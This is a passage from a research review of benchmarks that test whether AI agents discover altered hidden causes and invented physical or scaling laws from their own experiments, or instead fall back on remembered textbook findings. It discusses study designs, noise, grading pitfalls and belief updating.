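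### A laboratory with a different hidden cause

In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) changed the hidden state of simulated laboratories. Their 52 tasks come from the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering, and nearly all are based directly on the records of one real laboratory.

For each task, Wan and Zhu choose a point in the laboratory's work and give the agent the notebooks, raw data and interim conclusions that existed by then. The hidden truth is what the later records show. The agent requests experiments in ordinary language, and a second language model returns the results. It looks them up in the records where it can, and otherwise runs a program that Wan and Zhu fitted to the laboratory's measurements. Most experiments use part of a budget. At the end the agent writes a report, and a third model compares it with the hidden truth.

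In one task, a test for the sugar glycogen in oysters reads about 30% too low because a step that should transfer one microlitre of sample delivers only about 70% of that. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer step.

The quality of this kind of flip depends on how accurate the simulated laboratory is. In a check on 12 tasks, a language model that had only the task description gave results that contradicted the real records for 41% of requests. With the records and the fitted programs, the rate fell to 2%. The tasks are also hard. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100, and Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2. A run scores zero if it doesn't get full credit on every point that Wan and Zhu consider essential.

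For the memory control, they created 11 altered states. In each, they left the task description and all the supplied files unchanged but chose a different cause that the scientific literature documents for the same kind of problem. They then changed the hidden truth and the program that computes the readings to match. Before running the agent, they replayed an expert's sequence of experiments to make sure it still led to a passing report.

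The new cause must fit everything in the supplied files, since those still describe the original laboratory. In a made-up variant of the oyster task, the transfer now delivers the full microlitre, but the reference solution used for calibration is 43% stronger than its label. Readings would still be about 30% too low, because $1/1.43 \approx 0.7$, and the notebooks would need no changes. An agent that blamed the transfer would be giving the original answer, while one that weighed the transferred liquid, found nothing wrong and then tested the reference solution would find the new cause.

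Opus 5.5's conclusion followed the new state in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. It did not pass the other two tasks. In one it got only the direction right, and in the other it reached a conclusion consistent with the new state but hadn't verified that conclusion. Opus 5.5 did not mention the study behind the original task in any run.

Wan and Zhu left out the eleventh case because the agent never ran an experiment that touched the changed part. Excluding it is fair if the question is whether agents follow the readings they get, since this agent got no relevant reading. But an agent that is sure of the usual cause may never test for another, and leaving out such cases hides that effect of memory. Counting the eleventh case as a failure gives 8 out of 11. The sample is small either way, and the 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%.

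Opus 5.5 also seems to have remembered little that could mislead it. Without tools or data, it named the source of 9 of the 52 tasks, recalled the source's conclusion for none of them and worked out the answer for only two. It scored 43.3 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 it didn't recognise at all. Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and recalled one conclusion.

Wan and Zhu also set the budget to zero on 33 tasks whose decisive data were missing from the supplied files. Neither Opus 5.5 nor a smaller DeepSeek model passed any of them. This result is less impressive because many points require evidence obtained during the run, so even a correct guess would lose marks. The changed states are better evidence that conclusions depended on the readings, though they don't show an agent overcoming a strong memory.

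Machine learning researchers could build a similar test without a simulated laboratory. They could give the agent the logs of a training run that went wrong, let it request more runs of code it can't read, and change the fault hidden in that code. The new fault would have to produce the same logs.

### What the agent planned and what it then did

Before each run, Opus 5.5 read the supplied files and wrote a plan for the whole task. Wan and Zhu listed the key decisions about which experiments to do and how to do them, and checked whether the plan contained each one. They then compared the results of this check with the marks the run later received.

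| How the plan treats a decision | Share of available marks earned in the run |
|---|---|
| States it in full | 87% |
| States only the principle | 66% |
| Does not mention it | 62% |

The plan shows what the agent could propose before it had any new results. Decisions that the plan stated in full accounted for 61% of the marks the agent earned on these decisions, so general knowledge of how to run experiments contributed a great deal, even though the agent rarely knew the answer in advance. But the agent also earned well over half of the marks available for decisions that its plan never mentioned. This suggests that it worked many of them out after writing the plan, which a test that graded only plans would not detect.

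It would also miss the opposite problem, where the plan stated a decision in full but the run still lost marks on it. This happened in 11 cases. In nine of them, the agent carried out the planned experiment, then drew the wrong conclusion or left something out of the report. In a task about respiration in patients' cells, the agent regrew one cell line twice, got poor growth both times and still called the line normal.

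### Why these agents may have followed the evidence more often

Opus 5.5 followed 59% of flips on the single-cell questions and 8 of 10 changed states in the simulated laboratories. The difference could easily be chance, because both samples are small and their 95% intervals overlap widely. Neither study was designed to explain the difference, so any explanation would be interpretation.

The best-supported explanation is that agents had weaker prior beliefs about the laboratory questions. Opus 5.5 could answer most of the single-cell questions without data but hardly any of the laboratory ones, and the effect of hiding gene names is further evidence for this. The laboratory changes were also more believable. Each new cause was a documented problem, whereas some of the biology flips contradicted textbooks, and agents seemed less willing to follow those.

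The open format may also have helped. A single-cell agent had to choose from a list that included the textbook answer, while a laboratory agent had to write its own conclusion, and for some tasks the right conclusion is that the question can't be settled within the budget. But being able to say so probably matters more when evidence is missing than when it is reversed, since an "insufficient data" option did little to help on single-cell questions with reversed evidence.

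An agent that can run its own experiments can check results it doesn't believe. When Sonnet 5 suspected a labelling error in the eye-cell data, it had only that one file. In a laboratory it could have requested a fresh sample, and a second result that agreed with the first would have made an error much less likely. But repeating an experiment doesn't always help, since the agent that regrew its cells twice ignored both results.

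A designer could test the role of prior beliefs by telling agents in half of the runs that a published study had found the original cause. If those agents followed the new state less often, a strong expectation would be enough to weaken the effect of their own experiments. The designer should also record which experiments the agents requested, because the expectation might stop them from looking for another cause.

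## Replacing known laws with invented ones

Wan and Zhu could change the hidden cause in a simulated laboratory only by finding a documented fault that also fitted every notebook the agent could read. A law written as an equation is much easier to alter. The designer changes one term, and a program computes the result of any experiment the agent asks for. The designer already knows the new law, so no training runs are needed to find it, and a grader can compare it directly with the agent's formula. An invented law is a kind of flip, because the evidence supports a different answer from the familiar one. Nearly all existing tests of this kind come from physics and other natural sciences.

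### Gravity with a different exponent

Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses at distance $r$. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, quote an altered version from an earlier benchmark, in which the force falls more slowly with distance:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^{2}} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad F = \frac{G'\,m_1 m_2}{r^{1.5}}.$$

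Doubling the distance divides the force by $2^2 = 4$ under Newton's law and by $2^{1.5} \approx 2.83$ under the altered one. The constant $G'$ has different units from $G$ so that the right-hand side still has units of force.

Many measurements can't detect this change. Under both laws, doubling one mass doubles the force, so an agent that varies only the masses will never see a difference. Nor will an agent that measures at a single distance, because it can assume Newton's law and pick a constant that reproduces the reading exactly. It needs readings at two distances, from which it can calculate the exponent:

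$$n = \frac{\ln(F_1/F_2)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

If each reading has an independent random error of relative size $\sigma$, the standard error of $n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma / \ln(r_2/r_1)$. The two exponents differ by 0.5, so the standard error has to be well below 0.5 to tell them apart.

| Second distance ÷ first | Force falls by (Newton) | Force falls by (altered) | Standard error of $n$, 5% noise | Standard error of $n$, 20% noise |
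|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 times | 1.15 times | 0.74 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.83 times | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100 times | 31.6 times | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With 5% noise, an agent can tell which law holds by doubling the distance between the masses, but it learns almost nothing by moving them only 10% further apart. With 20% noise, it needs to increase the distance tenfold or take many repeated readings.

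These figures assume that the error shrinks along with the force. If the instrument instead has a fixed error equal to 5% of the force at the nearer distance, the error is larger than the altered force at ten times that distance, where the force has fallen to 3% of its original strength. The best second distance is then only about twice the first, and even there the standard error of the exponent is around 0.2. An agent may therefore report Newton's law because it remembered it, or because its measurements were too imprecise to rule it out.

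### Rearranged equations and added terms

The mildest alterations leave the law itself intact. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) began with the Feynman problems, a standard set of 100 physics equations. Language models often solved these within their first few attempts, which looked more like recitation than a search through the data.

For 111 of their 239 problems, Shojaee and colleagues rearranged a Feynman equation so that a former input became the output. In the case of gravity, the data would list the masses and the force, and the model would have to find

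$$r = \sqrt{\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{F}}.$$

The rearranged equations are about as complex as the originals, and the set excludes any that a model could solve without data. But the physics is still true, so a model that remembers the textbook law can get the answer with a little algebra. Rearranging an equation is therefore closer to rewording a question than to flipping a finding.

The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones, in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. In chemistry, for example, the rate at which a substance of concentration $A$ reacts often includes a standard term, $-kA$. An invented term might be

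$$\frac{kA^2}{1+\beta A^4},$$

which rises and then falls as the concentration grows. GPT-4o proposed both kinds of term and judged whether the combination was new. A numerical solver confirmed that the equation could produce data, and two experts checked that it was plausible. A model that knows the standard chemistry has part of the answer and must get the rest from the data.

The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems on which the submitted formula has the right form, whatever its constants. GPT-4o marked the formulas and agreed with human markers on 94.6% of 130 cases. The best systems solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems and 28.1% of those with invented terms. These scores come from small or old models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B), so they are weak evidence about current agents.

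The results without data are more useful for judging the design. GPT-4o-mini still solved 7.2% of the rearranged problems, despite the filter meant to remove such cases. It solved none of the chemistry, biology or materials problems with invented terms, and 4.5% of the physics ones. Adding an invented term therefore seems to block recall better than rearranging does.

### Changed laws in twelve areas of physics

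LLM-SRBench gives the model a fixed dataset, while *NewtonBench* (2025) makes the agent choose its own experiments. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, including gravity, refraction, radioactive decay and heat conduction. The benchmark alters the known law in each area, as in the gravity example.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the tasks as getting harder with the complexity of the hidden equation and of the system around it. At the simplest system level, the agent sets the inputs and reads off the law's output. At the harder levels, called simple and complex systems, the law is only one part of a larger model. An agent studying gravity might then see how a body moves but not the force on it, and would have to work backwards from the motion.

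A judge model decides whether the agent's formula matches the hidden one. According to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), it accepts algebraic rewriting, renamed variables and different fitted constants. But the judge has to treat an exponent as part of the formula's form. If it treated exponents as constants, Newton's law, with an exponent of 2, would match an altered law with an exponent of 1.5.

An online summary of *NewtonBench* gives GPT-5 the best result, with 75.9% symbolic accuracy overall and 40.3% on complex systems. It also reports that access to code made the stronger models worse. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that *NewtonBench* found that even a minimal amount of noise halved performance.

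Some of the failures come from poor measurements. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) ran 576 noise-free trials on the simplest systems with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. In some trials, the models experimented freely. In the others, a program first varied one input at a time, estimated how strongly the output responded to each, and fitted a power law to the readings, much as in the calculation of $n$ above. The model then proposed formulas, the program chose a few more measurements, and the model wrote its final law in a fresh session.

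On medium-difficulty tasks where the models could run code, this procedure cut GPT-4.1's measurements from 43.0 to 8.9 per trial. Symbolic accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 16.7% to 40.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Choosing the later measurements at random worked about as well as choosing points where the proposed formulas disagreed. The early one-at-a-time readings may account for most of the improvement, though Mandve and Fernando caution that they can't separate the effects of the procedure's parts. Neither model recovered any of the altered laws for harmonic motion, polarised light or Bose–Einstein statistics, which describe how energy is distributed among certain particles.

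Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined how a smaller model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, failed NewtonBench tasks. The most common error was a claim that the agent's own data did not support, sometimes because the agent had misread or made up a result. In about a quarter of the failures they classified, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. An agent clinging to a remembered law would behave this way, but an agent can hold just as firmly to a hypothesis it formed during the task.

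### Unfamiliar forces in simulated worlds

Wiemann and colleagues moved further from textbook physics. They argue that NewtonBench changes the parameters of known laws but keeps their general shape, and tells the agent which variables matter. (*Gravity-Bench-v1*, another earlier test, also includes some cases that depart from real gravity.) Their 22 simulated worlds contain particles that move under a force of the form

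$$\mathbf{F} = F_{\text{mag}}(r, \mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{q}_j, t)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{q}_j$ are properties of the two particles, $t$ is time, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction of the line between them. In one world the force fades exponentially with distance, and in another it periodically changes sign. Some worlds contain invisible particles or several kinds of particle that affect one another differently. The public world most like the gravity example is one that *EvoSCM* (2026) describes as having an anomalous power law.

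The agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and what charge they carry. It receives their paths with 5% noise, and can ask a program to fit the constants of a law it proposes. At the end it submits a working program for the law and a short explanation. The agent passes if its program predicts the paths of new particles with a squared error below 10% of their natural variation and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation against a human-written rubric.

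Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% within five. The best open models passed only 9.1% within five. The strongest agents failed mainly in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra dimension or an invisible kind of particle. In one failed run, the agent sampled too few moments to notice that the force was changing.

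Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they placed the particles themselves than when a program placed them at random, while the open models showed little difference. How much noise an agent could tolerate depended on the world. With two particles, explanation scores collapsed once noise passed 20%. With 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still scored high at 50% noise. Its logs show that it recognised the noise and designed experiments to reduce the effect.

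The instructions for DiscoverPhysics warn that the laws of physics "may differ from those in our own". An agent given this warning can't reasonably keep the familiar answer by blaming a strange reading on a faulty instrument. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave no warning and set no task. They put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and invited them to explore. In 14 scenes, one law was different. In one of these, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together.

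GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. A discovery had to be correct and supported by the agent's experiments. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge found all its reports inadequately supported. Astra's experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but most described only part of the law, for example that two red balls attract each other but not how the attraction changes with distance.

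Yang and colleagues then told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue about each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so not knowing what to look for explains some of its failures but probably not most of them. They also included an unaltered room, which works as a null edit. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on that room, either for describing altered laws that didn't exist or for explaining ordinary behaviour without good evidence. A designer who runs only altered scenes could mistake a tendency to report anomalies for skill at finding them.

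### Comparing real and altered laws directly

These scores don't show how much of an agent's difficulty comes from the alteration itself, because a task may be hard under any law. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs real laws with altered ones, keeping the inputs, instructions and permitted experiments the same within each pair. The alterations change coefficients and exponents, add nonlinear terms, or make inputs interact. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the correct equation for each version fails on data from the other.

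Twenty pairs start from well-known laws in the history of science. Another 24 start from relations in papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they came after the models' reported cutoffs. Most of the laws are from physics. Agents received no observations, received a preset batch, or ran experiments of their own choosing. In the easier version of the task, they received a formula containing both laws and had to work out which one applied. In the harder version, they had to find the law unaided.

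The table shows strict success rates on the historical laws with four preset observations. A strict success requires accurate predictions and the exact expression.

| Model | Choose: real law (%) | Choose: altered law (%) | Find unaided: real law (%) | Find unaided: altered law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 96.7 | 65.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 63.3 | 0 |
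| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found that all nine models they tested scored zero when they had to find an altered historical law unaided. They interpret this as interference from familiar knowledge. That may be right, but four observations are rarely enough to determine an unknown formula with several inputs. For a real law, a model can recall the form and use the observations only to confirm it. The result is therefore good evidence that the agents relied on memory for the real laws, but much weaker evidence that memory misled them about the altered ones.

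The condition with no data supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues score predictions as

$$S = \frac{1}{1+\bar{e}},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error divided by the permitted error, so a perfect set of predictions scores 1. With no observations at all, Astra scored 0.64 on the real historical laws. With four, it scored 0.999 on the real laws but only 0.44 on the altered ones.

Better evidence that familiar laws can mislead comes from the version where agents only had to choose. Both formulas were in front of them, and one observation at a point where the formulas disagree would be enough to decide. The strongest models did about equally well on real and altered laws. DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 92% to 48%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 90% to 40%. Mistakes in arithmetic should have hurt both versions about equally, so these models seem to have favoured the law they knew. (Some altered formulas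 may also be easier to copy out wrongly.)

The recent laws help separate the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty. With four observations, the nine models found between 12.5% and 20.8% of the real recent laws and between 5.6% and 11.1% of the altered ones. If the models had never seen these laws, most of that gap is presumably because the alterations made the laws more complicated. The gap for historical laws is far larger, as expected if memory helps with the real ones. But Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections differently, so subtracting one gap from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of memory.

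Choosing their own experiments instead of receiving a preset batch helped some agents and harmed others. On altered recent laws, Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. But with eight observations and only prediction accuracy counted, Astra succeeded in 65.3% of runs with the preset batch and 30.6% with its own choices. When an agent misses an altered law, designers should therefore first check whether it made a measurement that could have revealed the change.

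The strict scores probably understate success a little. When Astra chose between two supplied formulas under the real historical laws, its predictions were essentially perfect, but it passed only 81.7% of runs. An agent that predicts this well from a supplied formula is unlikely to have the wrong law, so the check for an exact expression may have rejected some correct answers.

### Recalling formulas from variable names

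Huang and colleagues measured recall separately. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems drawn from active research in six scientific fields, with published formulas and the data behind them. To test recall, they gave each of 14 models only a description of each problem's input and output variables and asked for the formula five times. If at least three answers matched the best published formula, they counted the model as having recalled it.

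All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, only some did for 61, and none did for the other 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, at 44.1%. These figures are a lower bound on what the models know, since a model might recall more formulas if it were given a fuller description of each problem instead of only the variables.

Huang and colleagues then created an altered version of each problem by adding new, scientifically plausible structure to a published law, such as an extra term in a formula for earthquake shaking to represent energy lost as the waves travel. They fitted the altered law's constants to the real data and made the simulator's noise resemble the scatter in those data. Each agent started with no observations and could make a limited number of queries.

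One problem, for example, replaced the Beer–Lambert law, which states that the light a solution absorbs is proportional to the solution's concentration and to the distance the light travels through it. All 14 models found the published law, and none found the full hidden one. A test that gave credit for the general form of the answer would have passed every model.

SciLaws-Bench gives this kind of partial credit. An agent gets 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for that form with most of the new terms, and 1 for the complete law. An agent that recited the published formula every time would average 50%. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Opus 5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.5 58.3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored within a percentage point of 50%. The share of complete laws, a more informative measure, ranged from zero for GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6.

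| Problems, by recall of the published formula | Agents found the published form | Agents found the full hidden law |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 models recalled it | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model recalled it | 61% | 12–13% |

Agents found the published form more often when the model remembered the published formula, but they did not find the rest of the law more often. This fits poorly with the claim that familiar knowledge gets in the way, because agents found the full law just as often on the problems every model knew. However, the two studies alter their laws differently. Huang and colleagues mostly build on the published formula, so a model that remembers it has a head start and only needs to notice that the formula leaves something unexplained. In the altered gravity example, the remembered exponent is wrong. The famous formulas may also be simpler than the obscure ones, which would make their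 hidden versions easier to find and could mask some of the harm caused by memory.

### Why a close fit can hide the wrong law

An agent that never finds the right form can still predict accurately. Take the altered gravity law with all the constants set to 1, so that $F = r^{-1.5}$, and compare it with

$$F = \frac{0.34}{r} + \frac{0.69}{r^2}.$$

Between distances of 1 and 4, the two formulas differ by only about 3%. With 5% noise and a handful of readings in that range, an agent could easily prefer the second formula and might explain it as two separate forces acting together. That explanation would be wrong even where the formula fits, and at a distance of 100 the formula gives a force 3.5 times too large.

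Agents make this kind of mistake in practice. In the trials by Mandve and Fernando, the structured procedure reduced GPT-4.1's logarithmic prediction error from 0.626 to 0.149. For large outputs, this means its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 instead of about 1.9. Yet GPT-4.1 recovered the right form only 5.6 percentage points more often. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of any model, but Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations and passed more worlds. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that in 48% of Astra's failures the missing part was the exact equation, and that strong models tended to fit polynomials.

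The same problem occurs with real data. Huang and colleagues also asked the models to improve on published formulas using the original data, then checked the proposals against known scientific constraints. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula had a peak that does not exist in nature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

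Performance on real data is also weak evidence of whether an agent will find a hidden law. On real data, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, but it found only the overall trend in the altered version. For a formula relating a crystal's refractive index to the wavelength of light, it did worse than the published formula on real data but recovered the entire hidden law in the altered version.

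NewtonBench's error measure can also make a bad formula look better than it is. It skips inputs for which a formula returns no valid number. Mandve and Fernando found one formula for refraction that gave predictions at only 770 of 4,259 points but still received a finite error score. The measure also ignores signs, so a formula that predicts repulsion instead of attraction can score well.

Checking the form directly avoids some of these problems, but a judge may reject a correct expression written in an unusual way, or accept one with badly wrong constants. Also testing predictions far outside the measured range helps, because that test depends on neither the judge nor the way the formula is written, and it would expose the two-force version of gravity.

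### Invented scaling laws

Scaling laws are the closest thing in machine learning to physical laws. They are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit them to small training runs and use them to plan large ones. No published test seems to have replaced a known scaling law with an invented one.

The closest existing test uses real laws. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects the records of past training runs and gives agents 30 problems, in each of which the agent must find a formula that predicts the results of larger runs. In one condition the agent sees all the smaller runs. In the other it has to choose which results to see, and it is charged for each one according to the resources the original run used, usually computation.

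When all the results were visible, the eight agents performed almost identically, with a median $R^2$ between 0.72 and 0.75. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.) When they had to buy the results, the medians dropped to between 0.24 and 0.57. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and typically spent only 4% of what all the results would have cost. Agents generally preferred cheap experiments, which often left out the conditions needed to predict large runs. Rival laws can agree on small models and diverge on large ones, just as rival laws of gravity can be hard to tell apart from measurements at two nearby distances.

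The data in these problems come from real training runs, so any published law that fits them is still right and the problems are not altered variants. However, Meng and colleagues kept only problems on which a standard power law reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.8, so an agent that just fitted the usual formula would not do well on many of them.

An invented version would be easy to build. One well-known form, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

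$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Training costs about $6ND$ operations. For a fixed amount of computation $C$, the loss is lowest when

$$N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate, which is roughly that study's well-known advice. With a thousand times more computation, each should grow about 32 times. Suppose a designer builds a simulator with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The same increase in computation then calls for a model 100 times larger but only 10 times more data. The agent would request simulated training runs, with some noise in the results, and recommend how to divide a large compute budget between model size and data. If it recommended equal growth, it would be giving the published study's answer.

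As with gravity, the agent would have to choose its measurements well. It would need to vary model size or data while holding the other fixed, because always increasing both together could at best reveal the two exponents, without showing which belonged to which. The designer would need to stop the agent from training real networks, which would follow the real law, and check that no paper already reports the invented exponents. Agents would have less reason to distrust the results than with altered gravity, because these exponents are measured values that already vary between datasets, and no established theory fixes them at 0.3 rather than 0.2.

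## What success and failure on an altered task show

Suppose an agent answers 80% of a set of original tasks correctly but only 50% of their altered variants. The share of original tasks that it answered by recall could be 30%, matching the drop, but it could just as easily be 60%, depending on what the agent does when its memory doesn't fit the new setting.

Let $r$ be the share of original tasks that the agent answers by recall, and assume that these answers are always right. The agent derives the rest and gets a share $d$ of them right, so its score on the originals is

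$$r + (1-r)\,d = 0.8.$$

Suppose the agent drops a memory once its experiments contradict it, and then derives an answer. All its correct answers on the variants then come from derivation, so $d = 0.5$ and the equation gives $r = 0.6$. If the agent clings to its memory instead, it fails every variant whose original it remembers and can succeed only on the others:

$$(1-r)\,d = 0.5.$$

Subtracting this from the first equation gives $r = 0.3$, and $d$ is about 0.71. An agent that clings in half of the cases would have a recall share of about 0.44.

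The drop in score alone doesn't measure recall. The results above all hold only if deriving the answer is equally hard before and after the change. If the altered versions are harder, an agent with no memory of the originals might derive 80% of the original answers and 50% of the new ones, a 30-point drop without any recall. An agent can also recall many answers without its score dropping. If it can derive every answer, but recalls the familiar ones and runs careful experiments only when something doesn't fit, it will score 100% on both sets.

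A tester can learn more from the wrong answers. The agent that always clings to its memories would give the original answer on 30 of every 100 variants, while the agent that drops them would give it only when a failed derivation happened to reach it. Designers should therefore report how often agents give the original answer, as well as the pass rate. Even this isn't conclusive evidence of recall, because a badly chosen experiment can also produce the original answer. In the warm-up example, an agent that tried only very high learning rates might find that warm-up helps even in the altered network, and report this honestly.

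### Failing with nothing to remember

Agents can fail more often than this when they have nothing to remember. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated gene networks, each with 20 genes, three outside signals and three measurable traits. Every network had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. In up to 31 experiments, the agent could block or boost genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a change to return the traits to normal. A program generated the networks and the names were made up, so there was no original answer to recall.

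The agents named the right fault in about 28% of 420 sessions on 60 networks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 53% of its sessions. All seven models are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better, but the study is most useful for narrowing down why the agents failed.

Running too few experiments doesn't seem to be the main problem. Models diagnosed 26% of faults correctly when they ran more experiments than they usually did, and 29% when they ran fewer. The permitted experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks, so the necessary evidence was usually available.

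The agents did choose their experiments poorly. Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment discriminating if its result would differ between the true fault and a rival fault that explains the same symptoms. Only 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, barely more than the 19.2% expected from choosing at random. But the agents ran so many experiments that they saw a discriminating result in 91% of sessions on networks where such an experiment existed. Diagnosis accuracy in those sessions was still only 0.30. The agents typically ran another 16 experiments after seeing the result, so it didn't come too late. One agent tested gene G008 in three different ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, yet 14 experiments later the agent blamed G008.

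To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the records of 43 real sessions, nearly all by Opus 4.6, along with varying amounts of help.

| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The whole record, both candidates and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The whole record and both candidates | 51–74% |
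| The whole record only | 37–77% |
| Its own live session on the same networks | 9–58% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly if they were told what each fault predicted. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, some did no better than chance at choosing between the two candidate faults. They also read too much into results that couldn't distinguish the two faults, recognising them as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time.

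An agent that gives the original answer on an altered variant may be making the same mistake. It may have run the right experiment but not worked out what result the original finding predicted, and so missed the contradiction. Someone who found the decisive evidence in its log could easily conclude that the agent had ignored it in favor of a remembered answer. Doubt about strange data can't explain the failures in this study, because the network was invented and contradicts nothing a model has learned.

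### Whether agents cling to what they believed

The choice between 30% and 60% in the opening calculation depends on whether agents hold on to a belief when new data contradict it. In a study of chemistry and protein engineering, agents gave up such beliefs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search seven published datasets for the best combination of ingredients or mutations. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the recorded results.

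A judge model read the reasoning behind each batch and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred these beliefs from the choices themselves. To judge how the beliefs moved, they used a property of rational updating. If $\pi_t$ is an agent's current probability for some claim, then its expected probability after the next result is the same:

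$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_t] = \pi_t.$$

An agent that expects its estimate to rise should raise it now. If high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise, the agent is overreacting to new data. If estimates tend to move further in the direction they already lean, it is entrenched in its earlier beliefs. Errors in measuring the beliefs can look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high by accident will usually be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this.

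All five models overreacted and none was entrenched. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as in later rounds. The same happened when the researchers replaced the ingredients' names with generic labels, and when they disguised the problem as a choice among cars, animals and trees. If agents treated remembered findings this way, 60% would be the better estimate in the opening example.

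But the study didn't test a strong memory against conflicting data. The datasets were unaltered, and the models mostly didn't seem to know the best combinations in advance. Akke and colleagues removed an eighth dataset, on perovskite crystals, from the main results because the models appeared to have memorised it. An altered variant is more like Zhang and Li's gene questions, where agents followed the data far more often when the names were hidden. Some biases also persisted in the chemistry tasks. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) that belonged to the best combination. An agent that avoids an option never sees the result that would correct its belief, so it can stay wrong without ignoring any evidence.

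The models also tended to propose combinations close to the ones they had already tried, although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Instructing them to explore made no difference. They explored more when Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results from the prompt and let the models learn from those results only through a statistical tool. An agent that stays close to its earlier experiments could miss the change in an altered variant if its first few experiments were close to the published setting and the change had its effect elsewhere.

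### When a familiar method stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a drop almost exactly the same size as the one in the opening example, although their tasks didn't involve published findings. Their agents worked in a computer terminal on tasks ranging from file processing to machine learning. For each task, a language model studied successful attempts, identified a condition they depended on, and changed it without telling the agent. For instance, if those attempts saved their results in a certain folder, the model might make that folder read-only. The goal and the grading stayed the same.

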